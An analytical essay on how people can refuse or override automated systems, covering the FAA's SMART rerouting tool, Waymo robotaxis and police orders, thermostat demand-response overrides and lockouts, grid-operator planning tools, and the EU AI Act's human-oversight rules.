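One use of the FAA's SMART AI system is to find paths through bad weather. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), the FAA now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often have gaps aircraft could safely fly through. The rectangles are easy to draw and explain, and they leave a generous safety margin. Using the gaps gets more flights through but leaves less room if a storm moves unexpectedly. Pilots and controllers would then have to deal with the error.

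### The reported savings

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first weeks around Washington, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in total. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. The 180 flights average fewer than four a day over the 50 days between the launch and the national extension, a modest result for three busy airports.

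These averages cover only the rerouted flights. The net saving is smaller if some of those flights took other aircraft's places in a queue, and larger if they relieved a crowded sector. The FAA's announcement also did not include the number of recommendations that local managers refused. If managers accepted 180 out of 190, the advice may have been excellent, or they may have approved it without much thought. If they accepted 180 out of 2,000, either the advice was poor or they did not trust it. Knowing why they refused recommendations would be even more useful, since it could show what is missing from the 200 streams of data.

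### Objections from controllers, lawmakers and airlines

The controllers' union, NATCA, objects that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the FAA's SMART programme (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Leaving the union out is also a practical weakness. Swissgrid's control-room staff barely used a tool that they saw no need for, and air traffic controllers are well placed to notice when a route that looks good on a national map would be hard to handle in one sector.

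On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered their questions. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and had heard from several sources that front-line staff learned of the rollout only days in advance or not at all. The airspace is sensitive because a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to examine SMART. They worried that it could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

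The FAA replies that people check every recommendation and controllers still separate the aircraft. This is a good answer to the fear that a software error could directly cause a collision, but it is less convincing on workload. A bad forecast could send too many flights to one sector, and the controller there would have to separate aircraft she never chose to receive. Three groups of people see each recommendation before it takes effect, but each may assume that someone earlier checked it properly. Local managers with little training are also poorly placed to refuse a recommendation, and as in the off-switch game, a person who approves everything adds no protection.

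Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that a conversation with the FAA's Bedford partly reassured Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, a sceptic. But the lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before going national. The FAA extended SMART nationwide after 50 days, which left 40 days of the evaluation to run if it began at the launch. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. House Democrats were still asking for details of testing, training and oversight on 24 November, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

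Days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. An airline may have good reasons to keep a slower route, such as a crew that is needed elsewhere. An airline that refuses a detour others accept is like a driver who insists on the fast road, and a few such refusals would probably do little harm. The FAA should still publish the opt-out rule, because an airline cannot plan its schedule without knowing which changes it may decline.

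The dispute intensified on 13 November, three days after the national extension, when the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. There is no evidence that SMART was responsible. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's old telecommunications network. Duffy said that SMART was not connected to the systems controllers use to handle traffic. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The investigation was still open when officials gave their account, so the underlying cause was less certain than SMART's lack of involvement.

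More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. The FAA could hold the others at their gates, but controllers still had to keep those already flying apart using unreliable radar and radio data. An independent last layer such as TCAS is most valuable in these conditions because it gets its information directly from nearby aircraft, without the ground network.

### Seconds and hours

A TCAS advisory differs from a SMART recommendation mainly in how much time people have to disagree with it. In the example with two level aircraft, ten seconds spent checking with the controller would lose 250 of the 461 feet the descent was meant to gain. With two hours left before a flight reaches a crowded area, three groups of people can examine a SMART recommendation, and a manager can call to ask what it is based on.

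A mistaken refusal also does far less harm when it comes early. If a local manager wrongly turns down a typical SMART reroute, the flight takes about ten minutes longer and burns about 80 more gallons of fuel, and controllers can still change its route later. If a pilot wrongly ignores a TCAS advisory, nobody may have time to correct the mistake. In simulations, the remaining risk of collision rises almost eightfold when only one of the two crews responds instead of both, and manoeuvring the wrong way can be even worse.

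The people involved also know different things. A manager may know that a sector has several trainees on duty or that a runway is about to close, and such facts can easily outweigh a few minutes saved. During a TCAS alert, the crew may see something outside that the software has missed, but they cannot see what advisory the other crew has received. The software's advantage is greatest when both crews must act at once and in opposite directions.

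It therefore makes sense to require pilots to follow TCAS unless doing so would be dangerous, and to let local managers refuse SMART. The difficult cases lie between these two. If the FAA later used SMART to resolve conflicts 15 minutes ahead, one controller would have time to judge the advice, but a chain of specialists in two cities would not. The controller would need to see the reason for the advice on her own screen and be able to reject it in one step.

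Managers' right to refuse could also weaken without any change to the rules. The FAA's fact sheet lists new capacity for airlines, cargo operators and air taxis among SMART's benefits. At present, a manager who turns down a reroute can usually leave the flight on its original path with some delay. If airlines fill the space that better planning frees up, that path may be full, and a refusal in one sector could delay flights across several others. Managers would then face pressure to accept whatever the software recommended. To keep refusal practical, the FAA would have to leave some of the new capacity unused.

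## Obeying police officers and road workers

Police officers, firefighters and road workers can close a lane or wave traffic through a red light, and drivers are expected to follow them rather than the lights or the map. A driverless taxi has to work out from its sensors whether someone waving in the road is giving it an order, whereas an airline pilot knows whether an instruction comes from the controller or from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. In 2026, Waymo's cars failed to obey closures and police directions often enough that California banned them from its freeways.

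### What a car has to do to obey

Suppose a football match has just ended, and an officer is directing traffic at a junction. A driverless taxi has a green light, but she holds up her palm to stop it.

The software has to recognise when an officer on foot is directing traffic. If it classifies her as a pedestrian, it will wait only until she is out of its path. Officers in cars can be even harder to recognise. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Californian manoeuvre called a traffic break, in which patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash. Software that detects only a slow car ahead will try to pass it.

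The software must also judge whether the person has authority. A uniform or a marked car helps, but anyone can buy a yellow jacket, and Hogan asks what happens if an impostor waves a robotaxi through a red light. The car can never be certain, so it has to weigh the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the person has authority, obeying is better when

p × (harm from ignoring a real officer) > (1 − p) × (harm from obeying an impostor)

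If ignoring a real order to stop is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for an impostor, the car should stop when the chance that the order is real is above about 0.1%. For an order to drive through a red light, obeying an impostor is the worse mistake. If it is 100 times as bad as making a real officer wait, the car should go only when the chance that the order is real is above 99%. These ratios are invented, but a car clearly needs much less evidence to stop than to go. The drawback of stopping on so little evidence is that a prankster, or someone who wants to rob the passenger, could stop a car by raising a hand.

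Even a genuine signal can be ambiguous. The officer may be waving at the taxi, at the car beside it or at someone on the far kerb. If the taxi acts on a wave meant for the next lane, it may drive into traffic the officer has just released from the other side.

Once a driverless taxi's software has understood an order from a police officer or road worker, it must put that order above the green light, the map and the planned route. Avoiding a collision still comes first, so if an officer waves the taxi forward while a child is crossing, it should wait. Software can recognise an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo to the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but moved off before the lights went out. The cars also had a rule against holding up buses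 and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes concluded that the stopped taxi was in the way and followed that rule instead of waiting. Police issued 12 citations, though no collisions occurred.

An order can also send a car onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. Hogan's example is a robotaxi diverted onto a highway. An officer can let a driver ignore a red light, but she can't make a flooded road passable or the software competent on a freeway. The car should stop before the forbidden road, out of the way if possible, and connect her to someone at the company. If it just stays where it is, it may block the junction she is trying to clear.

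The taxi also has to keep obeying the officer when she is out of view. Suppose a lorry passes between them for two seconds. Software that plans only from what it currently detects will register a green light and no officer. If the taxi accelerates at 2 m/s², it will have moved four metres by the time she reappears. A failure of this kind led to one of Waymo's recalls in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer, and a collision then occurred.

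Finally, the car has to detect when the order has ended. This is fairly easy with a school bus, which turns off its lights and folds in its stop arm, but Waymo's cars still got it wrong. An officer may walk away without signaling the car to go. If the car sets off too early, it disobeys her, but if it keeps waiting, it may block an ambulance.

A car that got each of these six steps right 99% of the time would still mishandle about one order in 17, if the errors were independent (0.99 to the sixth power is 0.94).

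### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Another of the company's federal filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the events that led to the first pause. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

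A passenger wrote in a post the next day that his car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" and that he "felt utterly helpless" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and SFist (2026) reported that the company had stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

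On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of one. The second problem is similar to the school-bus failure, in which the software followed a sensible rule when another should have taken priority. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, slowed cars that might be in one and improved their response to emergency vehicles there. All the affected cars had it by 29 June. Waymo had resumed freeway driving four days earlier, and it brought back public rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

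The fix did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents listing eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two incidents that particularly concerned California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

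On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

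Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. Both included the newer sixth-generation cars, whereas the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had finished updating the software for that on 6 November, the day of the traffic break. The update was meant for junctions, so the traffic break doesn't prove that it failed, but it does suggest that a fix for one kind of police order may help little with another.

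At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes, and the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In November, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked, since most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

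### How a fleet can crash less and obey badly

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. Both figures could be right even if the cars are bad at following orders from police officers and road workers, because nearly all driving happens with neither in sight.

Suppose that over some large number of miles, human drivers have 10 injury crashes and mishandle 5 of their 1,000 encounters with officers or closures. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 1.8 injury crashes but mishandles 50 of its 1,000 encounters. If one mishandled encounter in 100 injures someone, these failures account for 0.5 of the fleet's 1.8 crashes. The fleet is ten times worse at following orders and still has 82% fewer injury crashes. The numbers of encounters are made up, but an average can hide poor performance in any rare situation in this way.

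Many failures never appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn, but that is too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each incident had a one in ten chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the eleven did.

An average also doesn't show who is at risk. Passengers and other road users benefit from a fleet that rarely crashes, but a car in a closed lane endangers workers who rely on the cones and may have their backs to the traffic. Because the cars run much the same software, one flaw can also affect many of them on the same day, as it did on 18 May.

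As a fleet of driverless cars grows, it receives rare orders more often. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they have no script for as the fleet expands. Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in California in September. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million trips would come up more than once a month in that state alone.

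None of this proves that Waymo's cars are worse than people at obeying officers. Human drivers also enter work zones and pass stopped school buses. Waymo's June filing counts the cars' failures but not the closures they handled correctly. A fair comparison would need the failure rate per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

The freeway ban seems justified, even though it could cause some crashes if passengers switch to human-driven cars. The crash figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the public had been able to take freeway rides for only about ten months in total, so the figures are weak evidence about freeways. The failures also came back after a fix that was supposed to end them. And the ban is narrow, since rides on ordinary streets continue.

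### What California and Texas require

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises rules that the state adopted in April. Police can send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override so that they can take control of a car. The DMV can also restrict where a company's cars may drive without suspending its permit. Some provisions applied immediately, and the DMV is phasing in the rest.

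Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The state will require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and will oversee their fleets more closely. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions that in Houston that year, one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane in March and another drove into floodwater in April.

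The state can withdraw a company's licence if its cars keep getting in the way. A fire crew that finds a robotaxi across the entrance to a street needs to know whom to call, whether the software is still driving and how to move the car, so the company's plan should cover all three. Ideally the procedure would be the same for every company, because nobody has time to look up the right one during a fire. But the plan mostly helps people deal with a car that is already in the wrong place, and doesn't help the car recognise an officer's raised hand.

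### Recognition, remote staff and digital closures

An order can reach a driverless car through its own sensors, through a person working remotely, or through a message from the authorities to the company. Only the sensors are fast enough when an officer steps into the road and holds up her hand. They also work without a phone signal and let her direct the car as she directs everyone else. But the system can fail at every step, from detecting her to detecting when she has finished.

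Remote staff can interpret scenes that the software can't, and they can talk to the officer. A remote driver controls the car, while a remote assistant advises the software, which still does the driving. California's rules set training requirements for both.

The distance a car travels while waiting for remote help seriously limits how useful that help can be. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 870 metres in the 30 seconds that California allows for responding to a first responder. The car therefore has to slow down or stop before anyone can help, which it will do only if it detects a problem. A car that drives between two cones because it hasn't recognised a closure won't request help. With its June fix, Waymo tried to address this by making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and giving remote staff more ability to assist them there, but the autumn incidents suggest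 that this wasn't enough.

Remote staff may also be overwhelmed just when officers most need them. Suppose a power cut disables traffic lights across a city, and each of 500 robotaxis needs a minute of help every ten minutes. That would occupy 50 people on average. When many calls arrived at once, some cars would wait at the junctions officers were trying to clear.

California's digital closures avoid some of these problems. Local emergency officials can send companies the boundaries of a restricted area. The companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter until the incident is over. One message can reach a whole fleet, including cars far from the officer. The company can also check who sent the message, so impostors are much less of a threat.

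Advance notices would suit planned roadworks best. All six of the April incidents in Phoenix involved planned construction zones, so accurate notices could have kept the cars out even if the cars missed every sign. Notices would suit a traffic break much less well, because a patrol car at 50 km/h covers 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, and the closed stretch would have moved on before the fleet had to react.

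Notices can also be out of date, for instance if a crew started early or moved its cones. A car should therefore use them only to rule roads out. A lane with cones across it is closed even if no notice covers it. If an officer waves the car into an area that a notice lists as closed, the car should stop and let a remote worker sort it out with the officer.

Companies can reasonably ask road agencies for more notices of planned closures, because the agencies already know where their crews will be and software handles a message more easily than a gesture. But an officer at a crash has injured people to look after and other drivers to direct. Requiring her to file a notice for every lane she closed would save the company engineering work but give her more to do, and its cars would still need to stop for her raised hand until the notice arrived.

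## Letting electricity customers and grid operators say no

When an electricity company's software cuts back a customer's air conditioning, any right she has to turn it back up usually comes from her contract rather than from law. Most such contracts let customers override the software, so the company has to plan for refusals to keep supply matched to demand. Engineers in grid control rooms can also reject what their software proposes, and European law will soon require some of these systems to let them.

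### How a utility cuts demand through thermostats

Under a demand response programme, a utility pays customers to use less power when supplies are short. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. In one, the utility texts or calls customers, who cut back themselves. In the other, the utility changes the thermostat's target temperature or switches off the air conditioning for a fixed period. A household can override the change but then forfeits the payment.

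Suppose the utility raises a setpoint from 23°C to 26°C. The air conditioner stops until the house has warmed by three degrees. Leaving out sunlight and the heat from people and appliances, the indoor temperature after t hours is

T = T_out − (T_out − 23) × e^(−t/k)

where T_out is the temperature outdoors and k measures how slowly the house warms. With k at 10 hours and 35°C outside, the house takes 2.9 hours to reach 26°C. At 40°C outside it takes 1.9 hours. After that the air conditioner starts again, so the saving shrinks even if nobody overrides.

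The thermostat measures only one room. *Unmasking the role of remote sensors in comfort, energy, and demand response* (Mulayim, Severnini and Bergés, 2024) used data from American homes with sensors in several rooms. During a demand response event, other rooms typically stayed comfortable for 70% longer or 40% shorter than the thermostat's room. If the thermostat's room is comfortable for 2.9 hours, a badly placed bedroom may stay comfortable for only 1.7. A person in that bedroom who overrides the utility early may look impatient in the utility's data, but she knows how her own room feels, which the thermostat does not measure.

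### How many people override, and why

A common estimate is that up to 30% of households override. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) gives the details behind this estimate. In a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, the utility National Grid cut peak demand by 27% to 31%. Up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event. Pathak and colleagues also give a figure of 30%, citing a 2017 evaluation that probably reports the same result. The 30% figure is therefore a maximum from long events in one programme, and a poor guide to typical override rates.

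The comparison suggests that shorter events would reduce overriding, although the long ones may also have fallen on hotter days. But covering the same period with shorter events takes more homes. If each home saves 1 kW, 10,000 homes with 30% overriding provide 7 MW for eight hours. Providing the same 7 MW in three shifts, with 10% overriding, takes about 7,800 homes per shift, or 23,300 in all.

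Kane and Sharma also modelled how quickly people change their thermostats, mainly using records from 1,410 homes with one occupant. On average, changes of 2°F (about 1°C) came about 30 minutes after the previous change, and changes of 8°F (about 4°C) came after 15 minutes. The model covers only changes people made, so it predicts how soon they will act but not how many will. More than half of the changes replaced a setting the same person had chosen earlier, and the records contained too few demand response events to study separately. The records are therefore better evidence of how discomfort builds up than of how people react to a utility.

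Pathak and colleagues sent short phone surveys to 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts, both after thermostat changes and at random times. Of the 220 replies that gave a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold. But 47% at least partly involved something else, such as another person in the house, a daily routine or wanting to hear a Zoom call. Only one mentioned money. The replies also covered windows, fans and clothing, and people gave them in autumn, so they don't show what would happen during a summer emergency. But they suggest that a model based only on temperature will miss many reasons. Pathak and colleagues also cite research in which personal autonomy was a motive for overriding.

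### When many households refuse together

A utility doesn't need to know what any one household will do if it can predict the total. Suppose 10,000 homes each save 1 kW unless the household overrides the system, which happens with probability 0.2. The expected saving is 8 MW. If the households decide independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40 kW, so the total will almost always be within about 100 kW of 8 MW.

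Heat can change everyone's probability at once. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024), in *CityLearn v2*, a simulator for groups of buildings, calculate the chance of an override from the indoor temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT))

The coefficients a and b come from thermostat records, but the table uses made-up values (a = −19.07, b = 0.675) and treats p as the probability of an override during a whole event.

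| Indoor temperature | Households that override | Saving from 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 10% | 9.0 MW |
| 26°C | 18% | 8.2 MW |
| 27°C | 30% | 7.0 MW |
| 28°C | 46% | 5.4 MW |

If the rate is 10% on mild days and 30% during heatwaves, and the two are equally likely, the average saving is still 8 MW, but the standard deviation is 1 MW, 25 times as large as before. The correlation between any two households' decisions is only about 0.06, so a utility that compared households in pairs might dismiss it. Enrolling more homes reduces the independent variation as a share of the total, but not the variation caused by heat. Savings are also lowest during heatwaves, when the grid needs them most.

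Nweye and colleagues fit their model only to homes where overrides clearly follow the temperature. In an earlier study they describe, seven of 20 occupants raised their setpoints at times unrelated to any environmental measurement. Leaving such people out should have a limited effect on estimates of total demand if their reasons are their own, because their overrides then largely average out. The greater danger is that many people will respond to the same hot afternoon in the same understandable way. A televised football final or a news story that made people angry with their utility could have a similar effect.

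### Reserve, payment or lockout

A utility that has promised 8 MW and gets 7 has to find the rest elsewhere. Programmes can face penalties for falling short, which came to $3.7 million in 2017, according to Kane and Sharma. The safest response is to hold spare capacity for the heatwave, in a battery, a power station or more homes. If 30% of households override, the utility needs about 11,430 homes to deliver 8 MW, 1,430 more than before. Xcel Energy paid households in Colorado $100 for joining and $25 a year. At those rates, recruiting the extra homes so that 30% can refuse on the hottest days would cost roughly $143,000 at the start and $36,000 a year, provided that enough households want to join.

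Payments can also discourage overrides while leaving the choice to the customer. They work best if the customer loses the payment for each event she overrides. Suppose raising the payment from $2 to $5 per event cuts overrides in a heatwave from 30% to 20%. The utility gains 1 MW and pays out $40,000 instead of $14,000. With two or more such events a year, this costs more than the annual payments for the extra homes. The actual effect may also be smaller, since people rarely mentioned money in the surveys. Poorer households would feel the most pressure to put up with the heat.

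The remaining option is to block overrides. Xcel did this on a Tuesday in summer 2022, when an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's house locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

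Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, stressed that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control. He also said that this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not override. That weakens the argument that customers consented, because experience had taught them that they could change the setting back, whatever the contract said. Talarico said he had no idea that a lockout was possible.

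The benefit was probably small compared with the whole system. Boston 25 News reports that Xcel has 1.3 million electric customers in Colorado, so the lockout applied to fewer than 2% of them. If each home saved 1 kW and 30% would otherwise have overridden, blocking overrides saved an extra 6.6 MW. Even a small amount can matter when supply barely meets demand, and the reports don't show how close Xcel was to cutting customers off. But only the people who had volunteered to help lost control, while their neighbours could cool their homes as much as they liked.

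A lockout can also reduce later savings. In the example with 10,000 homes, it raises the heatwave saving from 7 to 10 MW for one afternoon. If 2,000 households then leave the programme in anger, each later event in which 20% of households override saves 6.4 MW instead of 8. After two such events, the programme has lost more than the lockout gained.

Reserve therefore seems the best default, with moderate payments to reduce casual overrides. A lockout is defensible if the alternative is cutting power to whole neighbourhoods, since a blackout would stop the fridge and the lights as well as the air conditioning. Customers should know about the possibility of a lockout before they join. It should end automatically and release any home that gets dangerously hot or where someone reports a medical need. A temperature limit based only on the thermostat's reading could miss a much hotter bedroom.

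### Several plans for the grid operator

Grid operators have to keep high-voltage lines from overloading. They can pay power stations to change their output or, for much less money, reconnect substations so that the power takes different paths. TenneT's GridOptions tool lets operators choose between such reconnection plans. It covers a part of the Dutch grid with nine controllable substations.

Viebahn and colleagues explain how the tool builds its list of plans for the next day. It first estimates the line loads for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time of day, and keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for long periods. It then looks for the best sequence of these arrangements through the day. The best sequence depends on how much weight the operator gives to line loads, switching and simplicity. The software isn't given these weights, so it tries many random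 sets of them.

Suppose there are three plans for the most heavily loaded line:

| Plan | Highest load | Switching actions | Best if the weight on load is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105% | 0 | below 0.13 |
| B | 92% | 2 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| C | 85% | 6 | above 0.36 |

Each plan's score is its load times the weight w, plus its switching actions times 1 − w, and the plan with the lowest score ranks first. A tool that recommended one plan would have to set w for the operator. GridOptions lets her compare the plans directly, so she can choose plan B because a storm is coming, or plan C because she has enough staff to carry it out.

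The tool also offers options that differ in kind. It groups plans by the substations they change, then takes from each group the best plan on each objective and the best on average. If a repair crew makes one substation unavailable, the operator can pick a plan that doesn't change it. If her options were 20 slight variations on one plan, they might all change that substation, and she couldn't use any of them.

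Producing a new list of plans every day was impractical because operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and the calculations took too long. In its first deployment, the tool instead tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast, and developers and operators revised the list perhaps once a month. The shortlist will leave out some better plans on any given day, but that loss is worth accepting because an operator can't make a real choice between options she doesn't understand. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

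Later work still produces a list of options. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes a method that finds every plan for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. On the heavily congested day it studied, operators could avoid all overloads after the loss of any one component only by leaving their usual grid arrangement for a sustained period. The paper covers only that day, and its four objectives leave out some things operators care about, such as the number of switching operations between one arrangement and the next.

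Researchers have also used refusals to improve the options software offers. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed grid arrangements to an operator and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software, so operators don't have to reject the same impractical plan every day. But some reasons are temporary, and a permanent rule would hide a plan that the operator might accept next month. The software should record the reason with each rule and let operators switch the rule off.

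Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found that such tools are still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that their user interfaces are underdeveloped.

### Approving each action or stepping in

GridOptions can do nothing until an operator acts on one of its plans. For software that can act, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each important action, from a human "on the loop", who watches the software act by itself and can interrupt it. They recommend approval for restoring or reconfiguring service, where a mistake could do great harm, and supervision for steady operation. People are too slow to do either for balancing that has to happen within milliseconds, so engineers have to set safe limits in advance.

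Suppose one action in 100 is bad and would do 1,000 points of damage. If an operator must approve each action and catches 80% of the bad ones, the expected loss is 2 points per action. If a supervisor stops every bad action, but only after half the damage is done, the expected loss is 5 points. Approval is therefore better if waiting for it adds less than 3 points of expected loss per action. An hour's wait does almost no harm when the plan is made the evening before, and TenneT's operators accept a wait of that length.

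Approval helps less if the operator is overloaded. With 60 proposals an hour, she has a minute for each and no time for other work. If her catch rate falls to 50%, approval leaves the same 5 points as supervision, so it adds a delay but no extra protection. Sharma and Pursiainen cite crisis research in which stress increased people's misjudgements and narrowed their attention, and warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm operators.

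Faster software doesn't guarantee that a grid operator has enough time to judge its suggestions. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrated an assistant that suggests several reconnections in less than a second and leaves the final decision to the operator. The speed leaves her more time, but she still has to work out whether a suggestion makes sense. When there isn't enough time for that, the designers should reduce the number of decisions she has to make.

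### Too much trust and too little practice

An operator can also stop checking the software because it is usually right. Showing her evidence for and against several plans might prevent this, since she can't simply click "accept". Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions makes operators less likely to rely on it too much or too little in this way. The idea is plausible, but the main study of the tool's users did not test it.

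In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues observed all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators at TenneT. All eight completed a set of 11 small tasks, four of them without any difficulty. Their trust in AI tools averaged a moderate 69 out of 100. Workload scored zero, the lowest possible, but only three operators rated it, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did so well on the tasks. None of the tests included a poor recommendation or a stressful situation. The study therefore shows that experienced operators can use the tool easily, but not whether they would notice when it was wrong.

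Some of the operators skipped the drawings of the exact switching actions because they already knew the actions. This is normal for experts and probably did no harm. But if operators keep skipping the drawings after the plans change, a useful check can disappear.

Loss of skill is harder to detect because nothing goes wrong while the software works. Suppose a region has 100 congested days a year, shared among eight operators. Without software, each operator devises a plan about 12 times a year. If they adopt the software's plan unchanged on nine days out of ten, each devises one about once a year. They may then struggle when the software fails, since research on automation found that people were worse at taking over from more reliable systems. Direct evidence from grid control rooms is scarce, partly because tools like GridOptions are new there.

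Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify loss of skill as a risk and note that GridOptions does not directly support learning. They suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the software's. On quiet days, an operator could enter her plan before seeing the software's, which would keep her in practice and might reveal mistakes in either plan. The software could also alert her when it recommended something for the first time. Both measures would take some of the time the tool was meant to save.

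### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act includes an article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. It covers AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating, or in managing road traffic. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must let the people assigned to oversee it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

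- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The article does not require a person to approve every action, so supervision can be enough. It also does not define a safe state. Software that activates reserve power cannot safely just stop, so it would have to hand the task to an operator or a simpler backup.

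These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for critical infrastructure on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A grid company could therefore keep an older system outside the rules for years by leaving its design alone, which is a poor incentive if the design needs better controls.

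The 2026 regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or optimising performance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. There is a strong case for including a tool that helps operators avoid overloads, since overloads can lead to blackouts. The tool's owner could still argue that a bad recommendation alone endangers nobody because an operator checks every plan, but that argument would be weakest where operators had stopped checking.

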